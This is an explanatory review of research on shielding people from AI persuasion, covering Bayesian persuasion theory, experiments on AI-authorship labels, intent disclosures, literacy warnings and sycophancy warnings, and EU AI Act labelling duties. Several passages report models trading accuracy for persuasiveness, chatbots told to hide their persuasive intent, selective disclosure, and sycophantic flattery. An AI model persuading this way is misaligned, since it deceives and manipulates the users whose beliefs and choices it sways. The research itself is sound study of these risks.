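# Protecting people from AI persuasion: authorship labels, warnings, inoculation and AI critics

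## What would a fully rational receiver do with a persuader's message?

AI persuasion is the use of an artificial intelligence system, today usually a large language model such as the one behind ChatGPT, to change what a person believes or chooses. It can be a single written message or a conversation. Political campaigns, advertisers, charities and scammers all have an interest in it, as do people who want to talk a relative out of a conspiracy theory. Some proposed protections impose requirements on the company that builds the model. Others give the recipient a label stating that an AI wrote the text, a warning that the AI is trying to persuade, a lesson in manipulation techniques beforehand, or a second AI that criticizes the first.

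To judge whether these protections work, we need some idea of how a person should respond to a message from someone with a stake in the answer. Economists have a precise account of this, in which a *persuader* chooses what to say to influence a decision, and a *receiver* gets the message and then forms a belief or makes a choice. Here, the persuader is a language model together with whoever instructs it.

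### How far AI conversations move people

Much of the evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, 2025). They had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for a set position (seven turns and nine minutes on average), and then rated the statement again. The researchers measured the *attitude shift*, the change in people's stated views, against a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.34 points.

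The team also varied how the model argued, using eight different prompts. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, at 10.60 points. Some techniques that campaigners rate highly, such as framing an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to persuade. On average, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect across all the experimental conditions. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people have worried about since the Cambridge Analytica affair, added less than half a point.

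Of the 466,769 claims that the researchers checked, 81% were more accurate than not, but this share tended to fall where persuasion rose. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under the facts-and-evidence prompt and 78% of the time under the others. For a model with every factor set to maximize persuasion, the team estimated a shift of 15.9 points, with 30% of the claims inaccurate. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to persuade people. Telling one model to fabricate information raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but did not make it more persuasive. More likely, people respond to the amount of apparent evidence, and a model pushed to supply more of it gets a larger share wrong.

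Prompting a model to use facts and evidence does not make every model more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven newer models, and found that this prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive but the GPT models less so. GPT-4.1 raised the share of people on its side by 17.1 percentage points without the prompt and by only 12.7 with it. On an immigration question, conversations with four of the models raised support by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

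Volume of information mattered again when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with elite competitive debaters. The AI won by 4.6 points. Its lead over a coached group of the same debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. When the researchers followed up with participants five to ten months later, a single conversation's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

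### The judge and the prosecutor

None of this proves that people reason badly. Someone who hears twenty relevant new facts probably ought to change her mind a little, even if the facts come from an advocate. It is harder to say how much. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed that a persuader can gain, often substantially, from talking to a receiver who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the persuader is doing.

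The receiver in their model starts with a *prior*, the probability she gives a claim before the message arrives. She then uses Bayes' rule to calculate a *posterior*, the probability she gives it afterward. To find the posterior probability of guilt, she takes all the cases that would have produced the message and calculates the fraction in which the defendant is guilty.

*Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) describes a model called *Bayesian persuasion*. The persuader first chooses a rule that sets the probability of each message in each possible state of the world, and the receiver sees this rule. Chance then determines the true state, the rule produces a message, and the receiver updates their beliefs and acts. The model's strongest assumption is commitment, which means that after announcing the rule, the persuader cannot alter or withhold a message he dislikes.

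In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the persuader is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. The judge wants correct verdicts and considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts whenever the probability of guilt is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she convicts. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of the truth. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report whatever he finds.

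Take 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty. With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, because 0.3 is below 0.5, and she is right 70 times. With a perfect investigation she convicts the 30 guilty and is right every time. The prosecutor prefers something in between, an investigation that is blunt on purpose. It returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and also for 3/7 of the innocent, which is 30 people out of 70. The remaining 40 innocent defendants come back "innocent." When the judge hears "guilty," she calculates:

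P(guilty | "guilty") = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough, so she convicts 60 defendants, knowing that half of them are innocent and that the prosecutor chose the investigation to maximize convictions. She makes 30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals, so she is right 70% of the time, exactly as often as she would have been without the investigation.

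A *naive receiver* takes every message at face value and ignores the motive behind it. Given the same investigation, a naive judge convicts the same 60 people as the Bayesian judge, although she is certain of guilt in cases where the odds are even. But if the prosecutor realizes she is naive, he can order an investigation that returns "guilty" for everybody. She then convicts all 100 defendants, including 70 innocent people instead of 30. The Bayesian judge would recognize that a result returned for everybody carries no information, keep her prior of 0.3, and acquit.

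### What correct skepticism buys

*Skepticism* here means discounting a message because of the persuader's motives, and the correct discount is the one Bayes' rule requires. After hearing "guilty", the judge should put the chance of guilt at 50%. It would be a mistake to treat guilt as certain, or to put the chance below 50%.

A rational receiver's skepticism limits how often a persuader can succeed. Suppose the prosecutor has 40 innocent defendants come back "guilty" instead of 30. The judge's posterior falls to 30/70, about 0.43, and she acquits all 70. The general limit follows from what Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility, which means that the receiver's posteriors, averaged over all the messages she might receive, must equal her prior. If her prior is p, she acts only when her posterior is at least t, and the messages bring her to that point a fraction q of the time, then q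 × t cannot exceed p, so q is at most p/t. With p = 0.3 and t = 0.5, the limit is 60%. If she believed that only 10% of defendants were guilty, it would be 20%. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a persuader with less power to commit can never gain more than this, so the figure is an upper bound for rational receivers in a wide range of situations.

Bayes plausibility implies that a Bayesian receiver expects to move toward the persuader's side after some messages and away from it after others, with an average shift of zero. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants moved, on average, toward whichever side the AI model was told to defend. This looks like too little skepticism, but the evidence is only suggestive because agreement with a policy on a 0–100 scale is not a probability, and participants may have learned things about an issue that really did favor the side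 they heard.

A receiver who knows the persuader's rule can always ignore the message and act on her prior, so on average listening cannot leave her worse off. But it may not leave her better off either, and the judge gains nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same in a sales example, where a firm designs a free trial so that customers come away either sure that the product is not for them or only just willing to buy, and the firm keeps the entire benefit of the sale. Even a defense that trained people to reason flawlessly would therefore leave a skilled persuader with a lot of influence, and might leave people no better informed in any way that mattered to their decisions.

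If persuasion regularly makes receivers worse off, Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest, the receivers may not be fully rational. They make a similar point about lobbying. In their model, an interest group facing a rational politician should commission either a fully revealing study or none, depending on how far its aims diverge from the politician's. Industries that pay for slanted studies therefore probably expect an audience that is not fully rational, cannot commit to honest reporting, or have aims that the simple model leaves out.

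Commitment is realistic in some settings. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favors the accused, and drug companies must register a clinical trial before enrolling patients. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) uses the example of a company designing a trial for a regulator who will approve only drugs that look safe. Kamenica and Gentzkow's analysis still applies if the persuader can hide results, provided that the receiver can verify whatever he does report. A person talking to a language model usually has neither protection. She has not seen its instructions, and she will not verify twenty claims in nine minutes. If she guesses wrongly about the rule behind the messages, she also loses the floor, as the naive judge did.

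The model's predictions are also sensitive to small changes in the receiver's prior. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, describe a seller whose apples are good one time in three. He calls every good apple "probably good" and does the same for 49.9% of the bad ones. A rational buyer whose prior is 1/3 then buys about two-thirds of the time, but one whose prior is 0.32 never buys. Collina and colleagues raise the more basic objection that nobody can say where a prior shared by both sides would come from. The 60% in the judge example is therefore useful as a benchmark for whether real people discount a persuader's message too little or too much, not as a forecast of how they will respond.

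The model may describe persuaders more realistically than receivers. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used Bayesian persuasion to score language models on how well they chose what to reveal, with a smaller model as the receiver. Stronger models gained more from their messages, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) raised a very small model to the level of much larger ones. Cheng and You concede that persuasion between real parties may depart from the theory's assumptions, but their results suggest that developers can directly train models to disclose selectively, without the models having to lie.

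### Doubting everything, or telling sound from unsound

Suppose a warning label halves the attitude shift an AI produces. People who saw the label may have discounted everything the AI told them, or they may have kept accepting its sound points and started rejecting its unsound ones. Psychologists call a general tendency to accept or reject everything *response bias*, and the ability to tell sound information from unsound *discrimination*. They have separate measures for the two, but we can't tell from attitude shift alone which one the label changed.

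The table shows why the difference matters in the courtroom example. It gives the number of correct verdicts per 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty, for three kinds of judge and three kinds of prosecutor.

| Who comes back "guilty" | Judge who believes every message | Judge who disbelieves every message | Bayesian judge who knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 30 guilty | 100 | 70 | 100 |
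| The 30 guilty and 30 innocent | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| All 100 | 30 | 70 | 70 |

A judge who disbelieves every accusation avoids being misled by a prosecutor who accuses everyone, but she gets 30 fewer verdicts right when the prosecutor is honest. The Bayesian judge never does worse than either of the others, but she has the advantage of knowing which prosecutor she faces.

A judge who could tell individual cases apart would do better still. Suppose that, in the middle row, she recognizes half of the 30 false accusations without doubting any of the true ones. She then convicts 45 people, and her correct verdicts rise from 70 to 85, whereas extra doubt would have left them at 70. The gain lasts at least until the prosecutor redesigns his investigation in response.

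A person who doubts everything an AI says in a conversation can lose a lot of accurate information. At the average accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025, someone who dismissed 100 claims would reject 81 largely accurate ones along with 19 inaccurate ones. Accurate claims can also mislead, though, if the model has picked them to suit its case.

Without help, people seem to be bad at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In the experiments of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the receiver's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up." People were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

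Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this on questions with definite answers. Participants answered 30 puzzles in physics, probability, logic and general fact, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. On the first four questions discussed, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. Participants who got no feedback sided with the assistant 38% of the time if it had always been right and 48% of the time if it had always been wrong, which Jones and colleagues do not count as a real difference. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they sided with the assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong.

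That kind of feedback taught people which assistants to trust, but a conversation about immigration policy or a minimum wage will almost never provide it. Even with the feedback, people did not learn which claims to believe. When an assistant with a perfect record argued for a wrong answer on the fifth question, it still won people over more often than chance.

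## Does labeling a message as AI-written reduce its effect?

An *authorship label* is a notice that an AI wrote a message, or that a chatbot is an AI, with no mention of its purpose. It costs almost nothing, and several governments have proposed or adopted rules requiring it. Supporters hope that people will read a message more critically if they know an AI wrote it.

### One text under three labels

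Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote four messages of about 100 words, arguing against geoengineering, against importing drugs, for paying college athletes, and for holding social media platforms liable for what users post. Each contained facts or figures and a quotation from an expert, and the researchers corrected factual errors. They chose issues that few people have firm views on, so that the messages would have some persuasive effect for a label to reduce.

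Each participant read one message. Some heard beforehand that it came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy," others that it came from a human policy expert, and the rest heard nothing about the author. On average, people moved 9.74 points toward the message on a 0–100 scale. In the preprint of the study, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) give the averages for each group:

| Stated author | Attitude shift | Rated accuracy (0–100) | Willingness to share (0–100) |
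|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 | 64.8 | 45.7 |
| None given | 9.35 | 63.9 | 45.6 |

After adjusting for the topic and people's starting views, the researchers estimated that messages labeled as AI-written were 1.04 points less persuasive than messages labeled as human-written (95% confidence interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more) and 0.11 points more persuasive than unlabeled messages (from 1.73 less to 1.96 more). Neither difference was statistically significant, and neither were the differences in rated accuracy or willingness to share.

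Of the participants who got a label, 92.0% believed it, so most had noticed it. Without the AI label, many would not have guessed that an AI wrote the message. In the unlabeled group, 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

There is a hint of an effect among people who believed their label. Excluding the 86 who did not widened the gap between the two labels, with AI-labeled messages 1.82 points less persuasive than human-labeled ones (95% confidence interval from 3.74 less to 0.10 more, p = 0.063). If the labels made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time, just over the conventional 5% cutoff. But this comparison is weaker than the main one because it removed 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group. If people who see through a false label are also harder to persuade,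 removing them makes the human label look more effective than it was. Even in this smaller sample, the AI-label and no-label groups differed by only 0.09 points.

The AI label may also have reduced persuasion among older participants, who were persuaded 3.13 points less by messages labeled as AI-written than by those labeled as human-written (from 0.46 to 5.80 points less). This result remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The team found no evidence that the label's effect varied with party, education, knowledge of the topic or experience with AI.

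### No significant effect, or no effect?

The paper's title is slightly stronger than its evidence. A non-significant result is compatible with no effect, but it may also be compatible with an effect large enough to matter. The interval for the AI label against no label runs from a reduction of 1.73 points to an increase of 1.96, which is from almost a fifth less persuasion than the unlabeled message achieved to about a fifth more.

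To show that an effect is small, researchers use an *equivalence test*. They first choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter in practice. They then test separately whether the data rule out a reduction that large and an increase that large. They can call the two conditions equivalent only if both tests succeed. A small or noisy study will usually fail because its data are too imprecise to rule out effects of that size, even though it would usually "find no effect" in an ordinary significance test.

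Gallegos and colleagues chose their sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the AI and human labels. The intervals for both main comparisons lie entirely within 3 points of zero. Only the interval for the AI label versus no label lies within 2 points, and neither lies within 1. Among people who believed their label, the interval for the AI label versus the human label extends beyond 3 points. So the study is good evidence that this label does not remove a third of the persuasion, but little evidence about whether it removes a tenth. Gallegos and colleagues note that even a small effect could matter across a whole electorate.

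The comparison with no label is the relevant one for policy, since most proposals would label AI text and leave human text unlabeled. But the label tested here called the AI an "expert," which a legal notice probably wouldn't do, and a blunter label might reduce persuasion more. The messages were also sober and full of facts. Gallegos and colleagues expect that a label could have a larger effect if AI messages become more personal or imitate human appeals.

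### Conversations with a supposed human

A conversation gives people more time to think about whom they are dealing with. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o then tried to talk them out of it in two rounds of chat. Half the participants were told they were talking to an AI and half to an "expert," which many took to mean a human. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the "AI" and "expert" groups.

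At the end, 45% of the "expert" group wrote something showing they thought they had talked to a human, 21% correctly suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Boissin and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data and so can provide evidence for no effect. It favored a model without the stated identity by about 518,000 to 1. The rival model included the stated identity, the chatbot's conversational style, and every interaction among identity, style and type of belief. The ratio is therefore evidence against adding all these terms together, and we can't read it as the odds against an effect of the label alone.

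A later experiment with a very similar design found a large effect. For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the US and UK with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine, and the final sample was 554. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 debated a COVID conspiracy theory with them for three rounds. When people knew they were talking to an AI, their confidence in the theory fell by 7.06 points. When they believed they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, it fell by 5.88 points more (95% interval 2.58 to 9.17). The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought people would feel less judged by a machine. Participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and this rating statistically accounted for part of the gap.

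The studies differ in subject and date. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be warier of AI on questions about their own health, and that the public may have grown more suspicious of chatbots in general. Another possible explanation is that they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. This may have left only the more trusting participants in the human-label group, while the AI-label group kept everyone. The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but the researchers did not measure how trusting they were.

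Even if the 5.88-point gap is real, it does not measure the effect of adding an AI label to an unlabeled message, because Ballot and colleagues had no unlabeled group. The gap may come from distrust of the AI or from extra trust in a friendly journalist. Either way, the result gives a persuader a reason to pass an AI off as a person, at least on some subjects.

### Labels and credibility

Labels have a more consistent effect on how believable people say a message is. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects. The wording also matters. According to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, readers found a story labeled "AI-generated" less credible than one labeled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced." This may be reasonable,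 since the phrases describe different amounts of human work.

In an experiment on public health messages with 1,500 people, *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) found that telling readers up front about the AI lowered the message's credibility and reduced the amount of information they retained by 17%. Studies by Ji and Zhang also contradict Gallegos and colleagues on persuasion itself. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), a review, reports that in these studies an "AI-written" label made texts correcting false health claims less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for some of the loss.

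None of this shows whether readers got better at telling true messages from false ones. Testing that requires both kinds of message, which an experiment conducted in China in spring 2024 included. Each of its 433 participants rated the credibility of eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, written in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 wrote all the posts, of which four were accurate and four repeated rumors that an official fact-checking site had debunked. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice that an AI had generated them.

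The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones, the opposite of what the researchers had hoped. Among people with negative attitudes toward AI, accurate posts lost more credibility, and false posts about food safety gained less. The label therefore made people worse at telling accurate posts from false ones, which is a more serious failure than having no effect.

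The researchers suggest that people think of machines as objective, which helps false claims that sound factual, but also as cold, which hurts careful explanations. I think a simpler explanation is possible.

The researchers had used a pretest to pick accurate posts that readers found credible and false posts they found rather hard to believe. If the notice made people doubt their own impressions, because an AI can make anything sound plausible, both ratings would move toward the middle of the scale. The experiment used only eight posts and asked one question about each, so it can't separate these explanations. People elsewhere may also react differently.

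### Why credibility and attitudes can part

A label can lower a message's credibility without much changing its effect. Suppose a fact would shift a reader's opinion by 15 points if she were certain it was true. If she gives it a 64% chance of being true, it shifts her opinion by about 9.6 points, close to the average in the Gallegos experiment. If a label lowers her confidence to 59%, the shift is still about 8.85 points. That difference of 0.75 points is too small for a study of 1,601 people to detect reliably. To reduce the shift by 3 points, the label would have to lower her confidence by 20 percentage points. Real ratings are not exact probabilities, so these figures only show the rough scale.

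Some arguments can also persuade people regardless of who makes them. The message about college athletes argued that players deserve a share of the $18.9 billion that college sports brought in during 2019. Readers can find that reasoning persuasive and still dislike the idea of an AI writing it, so their ratings of the message's credibility may partly reflect their opinion of AI in general.

This can't be the full explanation, because the labels barely changed the accuracy ratings in the Gallegos experiment either. The word "expert" and the careful correction of the message's facts may each have helped keep those ratings from falling.

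### When should a label change someone's mind?

For a Bayesian receiver, the question is whether the label adds anything to what the message already tells her about the truth. In terms of odds (the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false), her calculation is:

odds after message and label = odds after message × P(label | message, claim true) / P(label | message, claim false)

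If true and false messages of this kind are equally likely to carry the label, the fraction equals 1 and she should ignore it.

The judge in the previous section hears 60 accusations, half of them against innocent people. Suppose software wrote 30 of the accusations and each of those carries a label. If 15 of the labeled defendants are guilty and 15 are innocent, the label doesn't help her. If only 10 are guilty and 20 are innocent, a labeled defendant has a one-in-three chance of being guilty, and an unlabeled one has a two-in-three chance. If she then acquits the labeled defendants and convicts the rest, her correct verdicts rise from 70 per 100 to 80. She loses this gain once the prosecutor starts writing his weakest accusations by hand.

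By this standard, the people who ignored the AI label in the Gallegos experiment may have been right. They had no obvious reason to think an expert AI less accurate than a human expert. They needed to know that someone had told GPT-4o to persuade them and to choose its evidence accordingly, but none of the labels included this. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, call labels about how content was made "process-based". Such a label helps only if readers can learn something about the content from knowing how it was made.

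People are less persuaded when a notice bears more directly on the AI's reliability. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), participants who were told that a language model was politically biased found it less persuasive in conversation, by 0.31 standard deviations with the stronger version of the warning. They also became slightly less trusting of AI chatbots in general and less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

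Authorship can be important evidence when a message depends on there being a person behind it. "This drug cured my migraines" is some evidence that the drug works if it comes from a patient, but not if a language model made it up. A thousand comments opposing a new law suggest that many people oppose it, unless one person generated them all. Experiments on policy arguments full of statistics leave out these cases, where a label should matter most.

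### What European law requires

The European Union has required some AI labels since August 2, 2026, under Article 50 of the AI Act. The main duties that bear on persuasion are:

| Who | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that provide chatbots and similar systems | Make sure people know from the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI | Cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person |
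| Companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-made | Standard editing, such as correcting spelling |
| Organizations and professionals who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that an AI generated or altered the text | Text that has undergone human review or editorial control, if someone holds editorial responsibility for it |
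| Organizations and professionals who use deepfakes (realistic but fake images, audio or video) | Disclose that the content is artificial | Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a less intrusive notice |

Only the duty to mark output was delayed. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, systems on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2, 2026 to comply. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

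The exceptions allow a lot of unlabeled AI persuasion. A lobby group can publish an AI-written article without a label if a knowledgeable person reviews its substance and the group takes editorial responsibility, though the European Commission says a spelling check is not enough. The Act does not cover someone who posts AI-written political arguments as a private hobby. Even when a chatbot has to identify itself as an AI, Article 50 does not require it to reveal who instructed it or what they want.

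The Commission expects the rules to reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation" (*Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations*, 2026). They may well reduce deception about who is speaking, which is worthwhile even if people remain just as easy to persuade. A chatbot that must identify itself can't pose as a sympathetic journalist, and Ballot and colleagues' results suggest that this pose can work.

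Honest organizations may benefit from labels too. In the public health experiment, readers who learned only afterward that an AI had written the message lost considerable trust in the organization behind it, while readers who were told at the start kept their trust. Readers had not suspected an AI on their own, so an agency might be tempted not to disclose that it used one.

Labels can also help people decide what to read. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief on the Gallegos experiment, recommends combining labels with media literacy education and measures that limit the spread of AI-generated content. The machine-readable marks could help limit that spread. A platform could use them to find a thousand AI-written comments and show them to fewer people, which would reduce their reach even if labels made no one more skeptical.

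## Does telling people that the AI is trying to persuade them reduce its effect?

An authorship label tells people what wrote a message. An *intent disclosure* tells them that the AI is trying to change their minds, and sometimes also which position it will argue for and how. In 2026, two research teams found that such notices cut the effect of political conversations with an AI by about half. Other teams tried similar notices with flattering chatbots, shopping assistants and investment advice, and found that they made little or no difference.

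### Why a warning might work

The usual reason to expect a warning to reduce the AI's influence is the *persuasion knowledge model*, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in consumer research in 1994. Over their lives, people learn how salespeople, advertisers and politicians try to influence them. They can use this knowledge to question why someone is telling them something, but only if they recognize the tactic. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, conclude from later research on the model that a disclosure changes people's responses if it reveals an intent they had not noticed, and adds little if the intent was already obvious. For example, few viewers need to be told that a television commercial is meant to sell them something.

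Psychologists studied such warnings long before chatbots. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, combined the existing experiments in two meta-analyses. Warnings generally produced resistance when the persuader then delivered the appeal, or when the topic involved people and had immediate consequences for them. People prepared by strengthening their own views. On less involving topics, however, a warning moved people toward the persuader's position before they heard the argument. Wood and Quinn suggest that a warning can threaten either a person's attitudes or her self-image. Someone who dislikes seeing herself as gullible might move toward the position early so that she can regard the new opinion as her own.

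A Bayesian skeptic would decide how much to discount a message by considering its source's motives. Neither reaction involves that judgment, so a person who rehearses her own reasons before the message arrives may resist a good argument as firmly as a bad one.

### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

In late July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults chat with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policy issues. They took the issues and a facts-and-evidence prompt from the large experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, favoring issues on which AI had been most persuasive. The prompt tells the model not to reveal that it is trying to persuade. Each chat lasted two to six rounds, and the researchers presented it as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

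About a third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card with the European Union's official "AI generated" badge and a sentence explaining that their partner was a chatbot, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. The rest saw the same card with added text stating that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion," which position it would defend, and that it had orders not to admit this during the conversation. The card also quoted the first part of the chatbot's instructions and listed its methods as facts, evidence, data and expert opinions. Participants had to wait at least ten seconds before clicking past either card. The chatbot had no information on which notice a person had seen, so it could not adapt to it.

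| Notice | Attitude shift (0–100 scale) | Share who said afterward that they had talked to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 98% |
| AI label | 13.1 | 99% |
| AI label plus intent and instructions | 6.3 | 99% |

After adjusting for people's starting attitudes, the researchers estimated the AI label's effect at 0.06 points (90% confidence interval from 1.97 less persuasion to 2.08 more). This interval falls well within the 3.7-point margin they had chosen in advance for their equivalence test, and would fit within a margin of 2.1. The label therefore probably removed no more than about a sixth of the persuasion, which is a tighter limit than Gallegos and colleagues could set for written messages. The last column suggests that the label did so little because people already knew they were talking to a machine. Even among those who saw no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one.

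Adding the intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.83 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.40 to 9.26). The estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 issues, but the statistical method makes such agreement more likely because it pulls each issue's estimate toward the overall average. A fifth of the people who saw the disclosure could not correctly recall it afterward. In an unplanned analysis that allows for this, the researchers estimated a reduction of 8.57 points among people who took in the disclosure.

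People who saw the disclosure reported looking for flaws and arguing back in their heads more than the others did. They also disagreed more openly in the chat, where 15.5% used an explicit phrase of disagreement, such as "not convinced," compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. They found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. This looks like the resistance that the persuasion knowledge model predicts, but the researchers asked about it only after measuring attitudes, so they can't show that it caused the smaller shift.

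The experiment required at least two rounds of chat, so it also can't show how many people would have closed the window after reading the card. In a real campaign, people leaving the chat might be a large part of the card's effect.

### A general warning

A notice like this requires the operator to disclose the chatbot's instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning that anyone could issue. It told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may select information to favor one side.

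In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which relied on facts with some people and emotional appeals with others. The outcome was an average of five measures, including a choice of which of two charities should receive $100. In the second study, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political issues with Grok 4.5. Some saw an extra line saying that this particular AI had instructions to make them agree, or disagree, with a statement on that issue.

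| Warning | Reduction in the attitude shift, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General, first study | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| General, second study | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| General plus direction, second study | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |

The second study's result is borderline on its own. Pooling both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimated that the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). They had run no other studies of such warnings on political persuasion, so they can't have reported only the successful ones.

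The exact percentage deserves some caution because it depends on how the results are pooled. Pooled in points, the reduction was only 2.06, about a quarter of the average 8.42-point movement in the unwarned groups, rather than half. The two figures can differ because an average of percentages need not equal the ratio of two averages, particularly when topics vary as much as these did. The interval for the 8.42 runs from 0.50 to 16.34.

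Another feature of the design may make the raw comparison understate the share of real persuasion that the warnings removed. The AI always argued against a person's initial view unless she started near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between, so some of the movement toward the AI's side was not persuasion, and no warning could have prevented it.

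Naming the direction made no detectable difference (p = 0.86), perhaps because the AI's first message already reveals it. But the result implies a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so naming the direction could still nearly double the effect of the general warning or cancel most of it. In the second study, 7.9% of people dropped out when they saw no warning, 10.3% when they saw the general warning and 11.6% when the warning also named the direction. These differences were not statistically significant, and leaving out the group with the highest dropout lowers the pooled estimate only to 45.9%.

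The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole. Trust fell by an estimated 0.83 points out of 100, and the interval excludes a fall of more than 2.35 points.

### Warnings about flattery

AI can persuade people without arguing. Models often agree with their users and praise them even when the users are wrong, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to reconcile with the other person. They also trusted the model more than a less flattering one and rated its answers more highly. Its answers were less likely to mention the other person or take that person's point of view into account.

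Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether warnings reduce the influence of a sycophantic chatbot. They had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives, over eight turns, with a version of GPT-4o that treated whatever the user had done as reasonable. Participants saw either no message above the chat, a notice that the chatbot was an AI, a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong," or the same warning with an added statement that such behavior harms people's relationships and well-being.

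The plain AI notice had no measurable effect. Both warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their sense that it was objective, and their interest in using it again. The warnings did not significantly change how much people thought they were in the right, or whether they planned to apologize or change their behavior.

| Outcome | Effect of the warning about flattery | Effect with the harms added |
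|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Seeing the chatbot as objective | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Believing oneself in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

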